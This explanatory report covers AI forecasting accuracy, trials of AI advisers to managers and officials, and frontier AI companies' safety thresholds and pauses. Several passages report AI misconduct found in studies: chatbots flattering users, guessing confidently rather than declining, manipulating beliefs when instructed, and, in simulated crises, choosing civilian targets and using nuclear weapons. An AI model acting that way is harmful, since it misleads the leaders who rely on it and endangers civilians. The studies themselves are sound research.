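AI systems now forecast clearly defined events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and they can work on questions that people find dull. A ministry that wants to forecast teacher shortages in one region, for example, no longer has to find 100 people willing to spend weeks on the question. Whether leaders make better decisions with an AI adviser is much less certain. In trials, AI advice has made some people more accurate and others only more confident, and hardly any of those people were senior officials.

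### How an AI forecaster works

A language model's training data ends months before anyone asks it a question, so developers build a system around the model that looks up recent news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one from the investment firm Bridgewater:

1. Several copies of a model work on the question separately. Each searches the news, reads what it finds and uses that to choose its next search.
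2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for points on which the others disagree and runs more searches to settle them.
4. The system combines the results into one probability, and a formula moves it further from 50%.

The system needs many attempts at each forecast because a single attempt is erratic and may miss a crucial article or use the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues first had a supervisor model read all the forecasts and choose the final number. It did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor became useful only when they had it find disagreements among the forecasts and check the facts behind them.

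The last step corrects for forecasts that are too close to 50%. A model may give a 60% probability to an event that really has an 85% chance. The correction is a general form of the formula that tournament organisers used on pooled human forecasts, and it has the same weakness with rare dangers. With an exponent of 2, it turns a 5% chance of a disaster into 0.3%, which is low enough to make a leader drop the crisis plan in the earlier example. Anyone who uses such a system to forecast disasters should also see the probability from before this step.

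### How accurate the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction sites.

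The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though teams that share information do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimates become less reliable with time.

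Live tournaments avoid the problem because people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Metaculus matches ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". The table is based on *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the people won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
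|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the people and the bots in the last two seasons is small enough that it could be due to chance. Metaculus found that in the spring, the people did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, a bot was leading on 20 August 2026 and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

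Some of this accuracy comes from copying market prices. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives systems the current price, and a system can score well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August and found that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. So if a busy market already covers a leader's question, the leader can look up the price. AI systems are most valuable on questions without a market, but there is less evidence of their accuracy on those. Still, Bridgewater's system did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's prices beat the prices alone, so it must have added some information and not only copied the market.

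AI systems are also weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind leaders mostly need. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute still think the systems are behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new test is under way.

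Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. In the earlier example of a test for flaws, the chance of a flaw is 31% if the company delays a model and 3% if it releases one. A careless reader would conclude that delays cause flaws, but the company delays because the test raised an alarm. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

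### What happens when people consult an AI adviser

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group had a chatbot instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had a deliberately bad chatbot, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The rest had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Compared with that last group, people with the superforecaster chatbot made errors 24% smaller, and people with the overconfident one made errors 28% smaller.

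A single question about Bitcoin produced much of that odd result. Without that question, the good adviser cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People evidently did not just copy the advisers' numbers. The bad adviser's migrant forecast was 471% too high, yet its users did about as well on that question as people without forecasting help. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much AI helps compared with working alone. The model also dates from 2023.

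*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports a 2025 experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and forecast what it would be a month later. Some, chosen at random, then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked in small groups. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate. The groups lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast to the decimal place, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

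The accuracy result is weak evidence, because everyone was forecasting one share over one month. If Nvidia had soared, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The shift towards optimism is more informative, since it did not depend on what the share did next. A likely cause is that the chatbot extrapolated from past returns. The finance professor Clifton Green, in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), describes tests in which language models ranked shares largely in this way, and careful instructions reduced the tendency only modestly. The executives' chatbot also lacked live market data, which current systems have. No group used the chatbot and then discussed their forecasts, although a sensible company would probably do both.

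The largest newer trial found that the benefit depends on the user. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, randomly assigned 976 managers to work on a business strategy alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a purpose-built system whose separate assistants guide users through a theory of why the strategy should work. Both kinds of AI made managers more confident. The ordinary chatbot modestly improved the strategies, as judged by experts, but the purpose-built system did not on average. It did improve the strategies of experienced managers, without making them more confident. Highly educated managers gained confidence without producing better strategies, which *Beyond Black Boxes* calls a possible "expertise trap". A highly educated minister who is new to the job would be a poor candidate for such a system.

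Adding human judgment to an AI's predictions sometimes doesn't improve them. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers and a range of AI models to judge which of 30 technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the campaigns were still running. The best model ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human, and combining people with AI did not beat the best model alone. The comparison slightly favours the AI because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best, but several other models also beat every human. heise online's *AI as boss* reports on an older Cambridge simulation in which GPT-4o, playing a car company's chief executive, outperformed human players on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events, which is a reason for caution about handing decisions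 over to AI entirely.

The closest study to a trial with officials tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were better than members of the public of similar age and education at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who choose a military career may differ in other ways. An experiment with a few hundred working officials, using the kinds of question they face in their jobs, would be more informative than any of these studies.

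### How the advice can go wrong

#### Confident guessing

The same models that hedge on forecasts often guess at facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives an answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose a minister asks 100 questions and the model can answer 70 correctly. At a rate of 59%, it would also give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30, so about one in five of its 88 answers would be wrong. At 4%, it would give about 71 answers, of which about one would be wrong. The second model seems less helpful because it declines 29 questions, so a private office choosing software on first impressions could easily pick the first.

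#### Agreement with the user

Chatbots tend to tell people they are right. In tests by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), 11 models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than people did, and users trusted the flattering answers more. Leaders already have staff who guess what they want to hear, as British scientific advisers did during the pandemic. An agreeable chatbot would add to the problem while looking like an outside opinion. A vague question makes it easier for any adviser to supply the expected answer. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) found that clearing up ambiguities in business questions improved AI advice at every level of management, especially how well it kept to the limits the manager had set. An aide can also ask in one conversation how likely a plan is to succeed and in another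 how likely it is to fail. If the two answers add up to much more than 100%, the wording is influencing the advice.

#### Persuasion

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An adviser that persuasive is dangerous when it is wrong, because the leader may not notice how little evidence supports its argument. Hidden persuasion seems to be weaker. In a November 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is reassuring about matters on which people already have opinions, but leaders often consult advisers about matters on which they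 have none.

#### Many leaders, one model

Suppose that five ministries each consult an adviser who is wrong 20% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, three or more will be wrong at once only about 6% of the time. If all five ministries get the same answer from the same model, they will all be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Two rival governments using the same model could make the same mistake about each other in a crisis. Sharing a model could also help rivals reach an agreement, because if they trust the same forecasts, they would find it easier to agree on what the danger is.

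#### Whoever controls the system

The training data a developer chooses affects an AI system's advice, even when nobody intends it to. Boing Boing's *Harvard* reports a study in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's share price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and its errors were 13% larger, apparently because its training data included less of the bad news in the Chinese press.

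A developer can also change the advice on purpose, in a few lines of instructions that users never see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That change was easy to notice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested subtler influence on people's views of public policies and their investment choices, and found that a model instructed to manipulate could change what people believed and did. A prime minister who asks an AI company's model how strictly to regulate AI companies faces the same conflict of interest as one who telephones the companies' chief executives, but the conflict is less obvious with the model.

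### What governments and armies use now

Some leaders consult chatbots themselves. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These are modest uses, and nobody has shown that they changed a policy.

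Military use is much more advanced. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps American forces identify targets. A targeting team of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

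AI targeting systems such as Israel's Lavender help commanders decide what to strike, not whether to go to war. The public evidence on them is mostly about speed rather than the quality of decisions. People also still decide how certain they must be before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

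Some organizations promote AI for advising leaders well beyond what this record supports. The Pentagon has promoted language models for planning scenarios and supporting decisions, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). In December 2025 the Boston Global Forum, a nonprofit, announced an AI adviser for heads of state. The announcement doesn't show that any head of state uses the adviser or that its advice is good.

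### Language models in simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones* put three language models in command in 90 simulated wartime crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, and they accepted more civilian casualties as a crisis went on. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of about 3.5 civilian targets per simulation, compared with about 0.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5. A defence ministry that picks one model over another is therefore also making a choice about the risk to civilians, perhaps unknowingly.

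Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

As with any war game, the 95% is not a real-world probability, and the models may not have treated the scenario as real. People escalate in games too, as American officials did in Proud Prophet. A ministry needs to know whether a model escalates more than the people it would advise when both play the same scenario. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts and older models. The experts and models broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions. Repeating the comparison with current models would be cheap, and a ministry should do so before it lets a model draft military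 options. It should also test the models as advisers to human players, since that is how it would use them.

### Should anyone build these tools early?

AI forecasts cost much less than human ones, which is the strongest new argument for the early tools that 80,000 Hours wants. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per problem. The trial to test whether forecasts change decisions needs about 140 cases with a forecast. At $5,000 each, human forecasts would cost $700,000, while AI forecasts would cost very little. Michael Story objects that tournaments have to please their players. AI avoids this problem because officials can ask it the narrow questions they have, and ask again every morning.

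Waiting is also risky, because an institution that first tries these tools in a crisis won't know when to trust them.

But making forecasts cheaper does not make leaders act on them, and it could make things worse by giving ministers many forecasts that nobody has checked. The tools are also least proven on the questions advocates most want them to answer, including conditional questions and how fast AI will advance. Reliable tools can also make their users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people miss more of a system's mistakes when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

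These objections are better reasons to start with narrow uses than to wait. An AI system can earn or lose a reputation for dated forecasts within months. Its recommendations to invade a country or release an AI model can't be judged that quickly, so giving such advice should be the last role it gets, if it gets it at all.

### Safeguards

A published track record should come from the same version of the system that leaders will use, and cover the kind of question they will ask. If claims that a system makes with 90% confidence are true only 80% of the time, about 85 resolved claims would usually be enough to show it. An AI system can make that many forecasts in a day, although officials then have to wait for the outcomes. The questions should be about the future, because a system tested on past events may find the answers in its search results. Bridgewater's claim to match superforecasters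 in 2025 rested on questions that had already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 1.65% of the system's search results leaked information from after the forecasting date.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that models from different companies became slightly more accurate after reading each other's forecasts, while copies of a single model did not. Adding weak models makes a team's forecasts worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the best ten. Three or four good models from different developers are probably enough, provided that they don't all read the same market price.

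**Recorded reasons.** Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from experts, the public and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning. Such records have already proved useful. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest rate decisions, Good Judgment pointed out that the system's written reasons showed it had relied heavily on market prices. A reader who saw only the probability might have thought it was independent of the markets. Written reasons can still leave out what drove a forecast, so they can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

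Requiring a person to approve an AI's advice does little good if that person has no time to question it or always agrees. Overruling a machine can also be a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A leader can write down a provisional choice before reading the AI's advice, then record whether the advice changed it and why. After a year, the leader's office could check how often the advice had changed decisions and whether those changes were improvements.

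## How do forecasts and decision rules shape choices about frontier AI?

AI companies use safety frameworks to make some of their hardest decisions before the evidence is available. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks when regulating AI.

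### A decision made in advance

An AI company starts by defining a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at significantly helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers then check whether a new model can give such help. If it can, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. Finally, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

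It is useful for executives to set a decision rule before they have a finished model and customers waiting for it. But they have to write the rule for technology that does not exist yet, so someone must interpret its vague parts later, usually under the pressure the rule was meant to avoid.

The companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show how much the wording matters. The companies worry about this ability because a model that improves its successors could bring all the other dangers sooner.

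| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, tests of models' alignment, outside review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("critical" level) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
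| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates; a higher level covers full automation of a research team | Stronger security, and a reasoned case for safety before large-scale use inside the company |

A tripling in the speed of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's critical threshold. OpenAI's response is the most drastic of the three, but it comes later. Google DeepMind's threshold is the most open to interpretation, because "substantially" could mean almost anything from 20% faster to several times faster.

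Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine. A doubled rate would then multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress. An executive who confused the two could warn of a doubling far too early.

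### Deciding whether the line has been crossed

Anthropic had to apply this threshold in autumn 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined the company's research with access to a large amount of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

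That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to a document released on 9 November, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

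Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Still, much of the rule's meaning depends on a few vague words. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic has observed or expects, and the link to automation only has to be "plausible". One executive might call a 10% chance plausible and another might want 40%. The company also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

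Outsiders could argue about the decision because Anthropic had published the threshold, but they could not see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially on this subject, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

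### Who can change the rule?

AI companies write the safety frameworks that bind them. Anthropic put nine versions of its safety policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among those the company had changed since its previous report.

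The largest change came in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It has made some further commitments that apply when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The same problem arose in the earlier calculation, where a delay prevented little harm because rivals released their models anyway.

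OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

GovAI's analysts think, on balance, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They are probably right about honesty, because a promise that executives would break in a crisis falsely reassures governments. But the change also removes a reason for caution when caution would be hardest. An executive who can decide both whether the company has crossed a threshold and where to set it has nearly as much freedom as one without a rule.

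Anthropic has put some limits on that freedom. It publishes each version of the policy with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what it has altered. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. A simple further protection would be to apply any weaker rule only to models the company has not yet begun to train. Executives could then correct a badly written threshold without loosening it for a model they had already started training.

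The alternative is to give someone else the final say. Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, tests by government or licensed auditors, and evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Under the proposal, the government could also block a frontier model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects arguments over individual decisions to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. A regulator would need judgement as much as an executive does, but would not lose revenue by blocking a model.

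### What would crossing a biological threshold mean?

Leaders who know that a model has crossed a threshold still need to know how much danger it adds and how much a safeguard would remove. Researchers can use expert elicitation to estimate both. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

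Participants gave a baseline forecast and conditional forecasts. One condition was that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Another combined that capability with safeguards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen orders and customers, and AI developers would keep control of the most capable models and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions. The first column of figures gives the median expert's answers. The other two columns are calculated from the first, assuming the chance stays the same every year.

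| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths per year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 300 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% | 1,500 |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% | 4% | 400 |

On these figures, the safeguards prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. A minister can compare that number with the cost of screening DNA orders, which wouldn't be possible with only a declaration of "high risk". An AI company can't deliver the whole reduction by itself, because the safeguards include rules for DNA suppliers.

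But nobody will be able to check the numbers soon. If the true yearly chance of such an epidemic were 1.5%, there would be an 86% chance of none in ten years. If it were 0.3%, that chance would be 97%. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence about which estimate was better.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, they found that it already did. The condition was met within months of the survey, so governments and DNA companies had five fewer years to prepare than the experts probably had in mind. The 1.5% forecast may therefore be too low for the situation that arose. Or the test may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed, because answering questions about experiments is easier than doing them.

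### Forecasters who were too slow

AI also surprised forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast near-term events and disasters up to 2100, and spent months trying to change each other's minds. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but both did badly on AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to outcomes that had occurred by mid-2025.

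| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no claims, these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities together implies a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and multiplying the experts' implies 1 in 500, but this assumes the results were independent. Fast progress in AI would make all four more likely, so it is fairer to treat the misses as one large mistake about the speed of AI than as four.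 The participants also overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the mistake.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for new forecasts every month. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. This early result doesn't refute the 60% forecast, but anyone who saw a 40% chance of it taking more than 14 years probably didn't expect it within one.

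The AI Futures Project's forecasters, already known for expecting rapid progress, shortened their timelines in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. They said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

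The AI Futures Project's record is a reason not to automatically move every AI forecast earlier. In December 2025, the group had changed its forecast for fully automated programming to a date about three years later. Anyone who had automatically subtracted three years from its forecasts would have done well in 2026, but only by luck. The group's new dates have not been tested, and they rely on evidence from Anthropic that METR thinks can be interpreted in several ways.

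Widening the range of dates is safer than replacing one confident date with another. The early end of the range then matters most for precautions that take a long time. Suppose better security takes a year to build, starting now instead of a year from now costs 5, and a dangerous model arriving before the security is ready would cause losses of 100. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance that such a model arrives during the extra year without security is above 5%. Forecasts of 10% and 50% therefore both favor starting now. If starting early cost 20, the leader would need to know which forecast was right.

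A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, because people who expect the same progress can still disagree about whether anyone will control the resulting systems. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, which is a modest reason to give their views on AI more weight. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

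### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

A conditional forecast is useful here because it separates two things that a delay might achieve. The first is time for everybody to prepare. Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, which concerns only this first benefit. Dividing the time gained by the time spent waiting makes it easier to see how small the gain is.

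| Measure | Wait | Estimated delay | Days gained per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts late | 42 days | 2–3 days, to dangerous abilities | about 0.06 |
| Every new model waits before helping with AI research | 14 days | 37 days, to superintelligence | 2.6 |
| The same, with a longer wait | 60 days | 126 days, to superintelligence | 2.1 |

The last two estimates come from Gould and Bostock. The forecasts are for different milestones, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, then apply what they have learned when it starts. The waiting period applies again to each new model, and it slows the use of models to help build their successors.

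Lifland thinks the model he used slightly underestimates the effect of the late training run. Even if the true effect were ten times the model's estimate, the delay would gain less than a month, while Amodei hoped pacing could provide a year or two. A leader can therefore conclude that this is a poor way to gain time without putting much trust in the model.

But Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the forecast of two or three days doesn't help determine whether six weeks is enough for that. The company would need different conditional forecasts, such as the chance that someone steals the new model if training starts in November or in January. Suppose these were 3% and 2%, and that a theft would cause a loss of 1,000 and the delay a loss of 5. The delay would prevent an expected loss of 10, so it would be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous abilities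 at all. These figures are invented, and Anthropic may have better ones, but it gave none in the announcement.

Nobody will ever be able to score Lifland's conditional forecast, but the company could make parts of its own reasoning checkable. Before work resumes, it could record which security measures it expects to finish, which alignment tests it expects the model's predecessors to pass, and how confident it is about each. In January it would then have to decide whether it had met the higher standard, not just whether six weeks had passed. "At least six weeks" allows for a longer pause, but executives usually find it easier to keep to a date than to admit that a standard is still unmet.

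Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI development. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long alone. He therefore wants an early pause and an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Their most important conditional forecasts are about how China would respond if the United States paused, and neither gives a numerical estimate in these essays.

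### Limits on how well a model predicts text

A week before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of rule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text, because most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on this and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of such limits. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

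A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The measure of its mistakes is

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen before and $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those abilities will be.

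This measure is attractive as a trigger because a company can calculate it as soon as pretraining, the first stage of training, ends, and can forecast it beforehand. It also leaves much less room for dispute than deciding whether AI has plausibly doubled the speed of research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the same kind of data for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

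Kaplan also objected to basing a limit on the measure, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily manipulate it. The measure also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a limit would push companies to put more effort into that stage.

Ivanov quantifies this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so abilities that would otherwise take 12 months would take up to 23. Across Ivanov's range, that upper bound varies from 16 to 34 months. Ivanov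 warns that the result may well not carry over, especially if companies moved all their effort to methods the limit didn't cover.

Log-perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, because it is the average error per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total error, the sum of all the $-\ln p_t$, of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.59. A limit of 0.70 would allow the first model and forbid the second. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead, and by using one shared set of texts.

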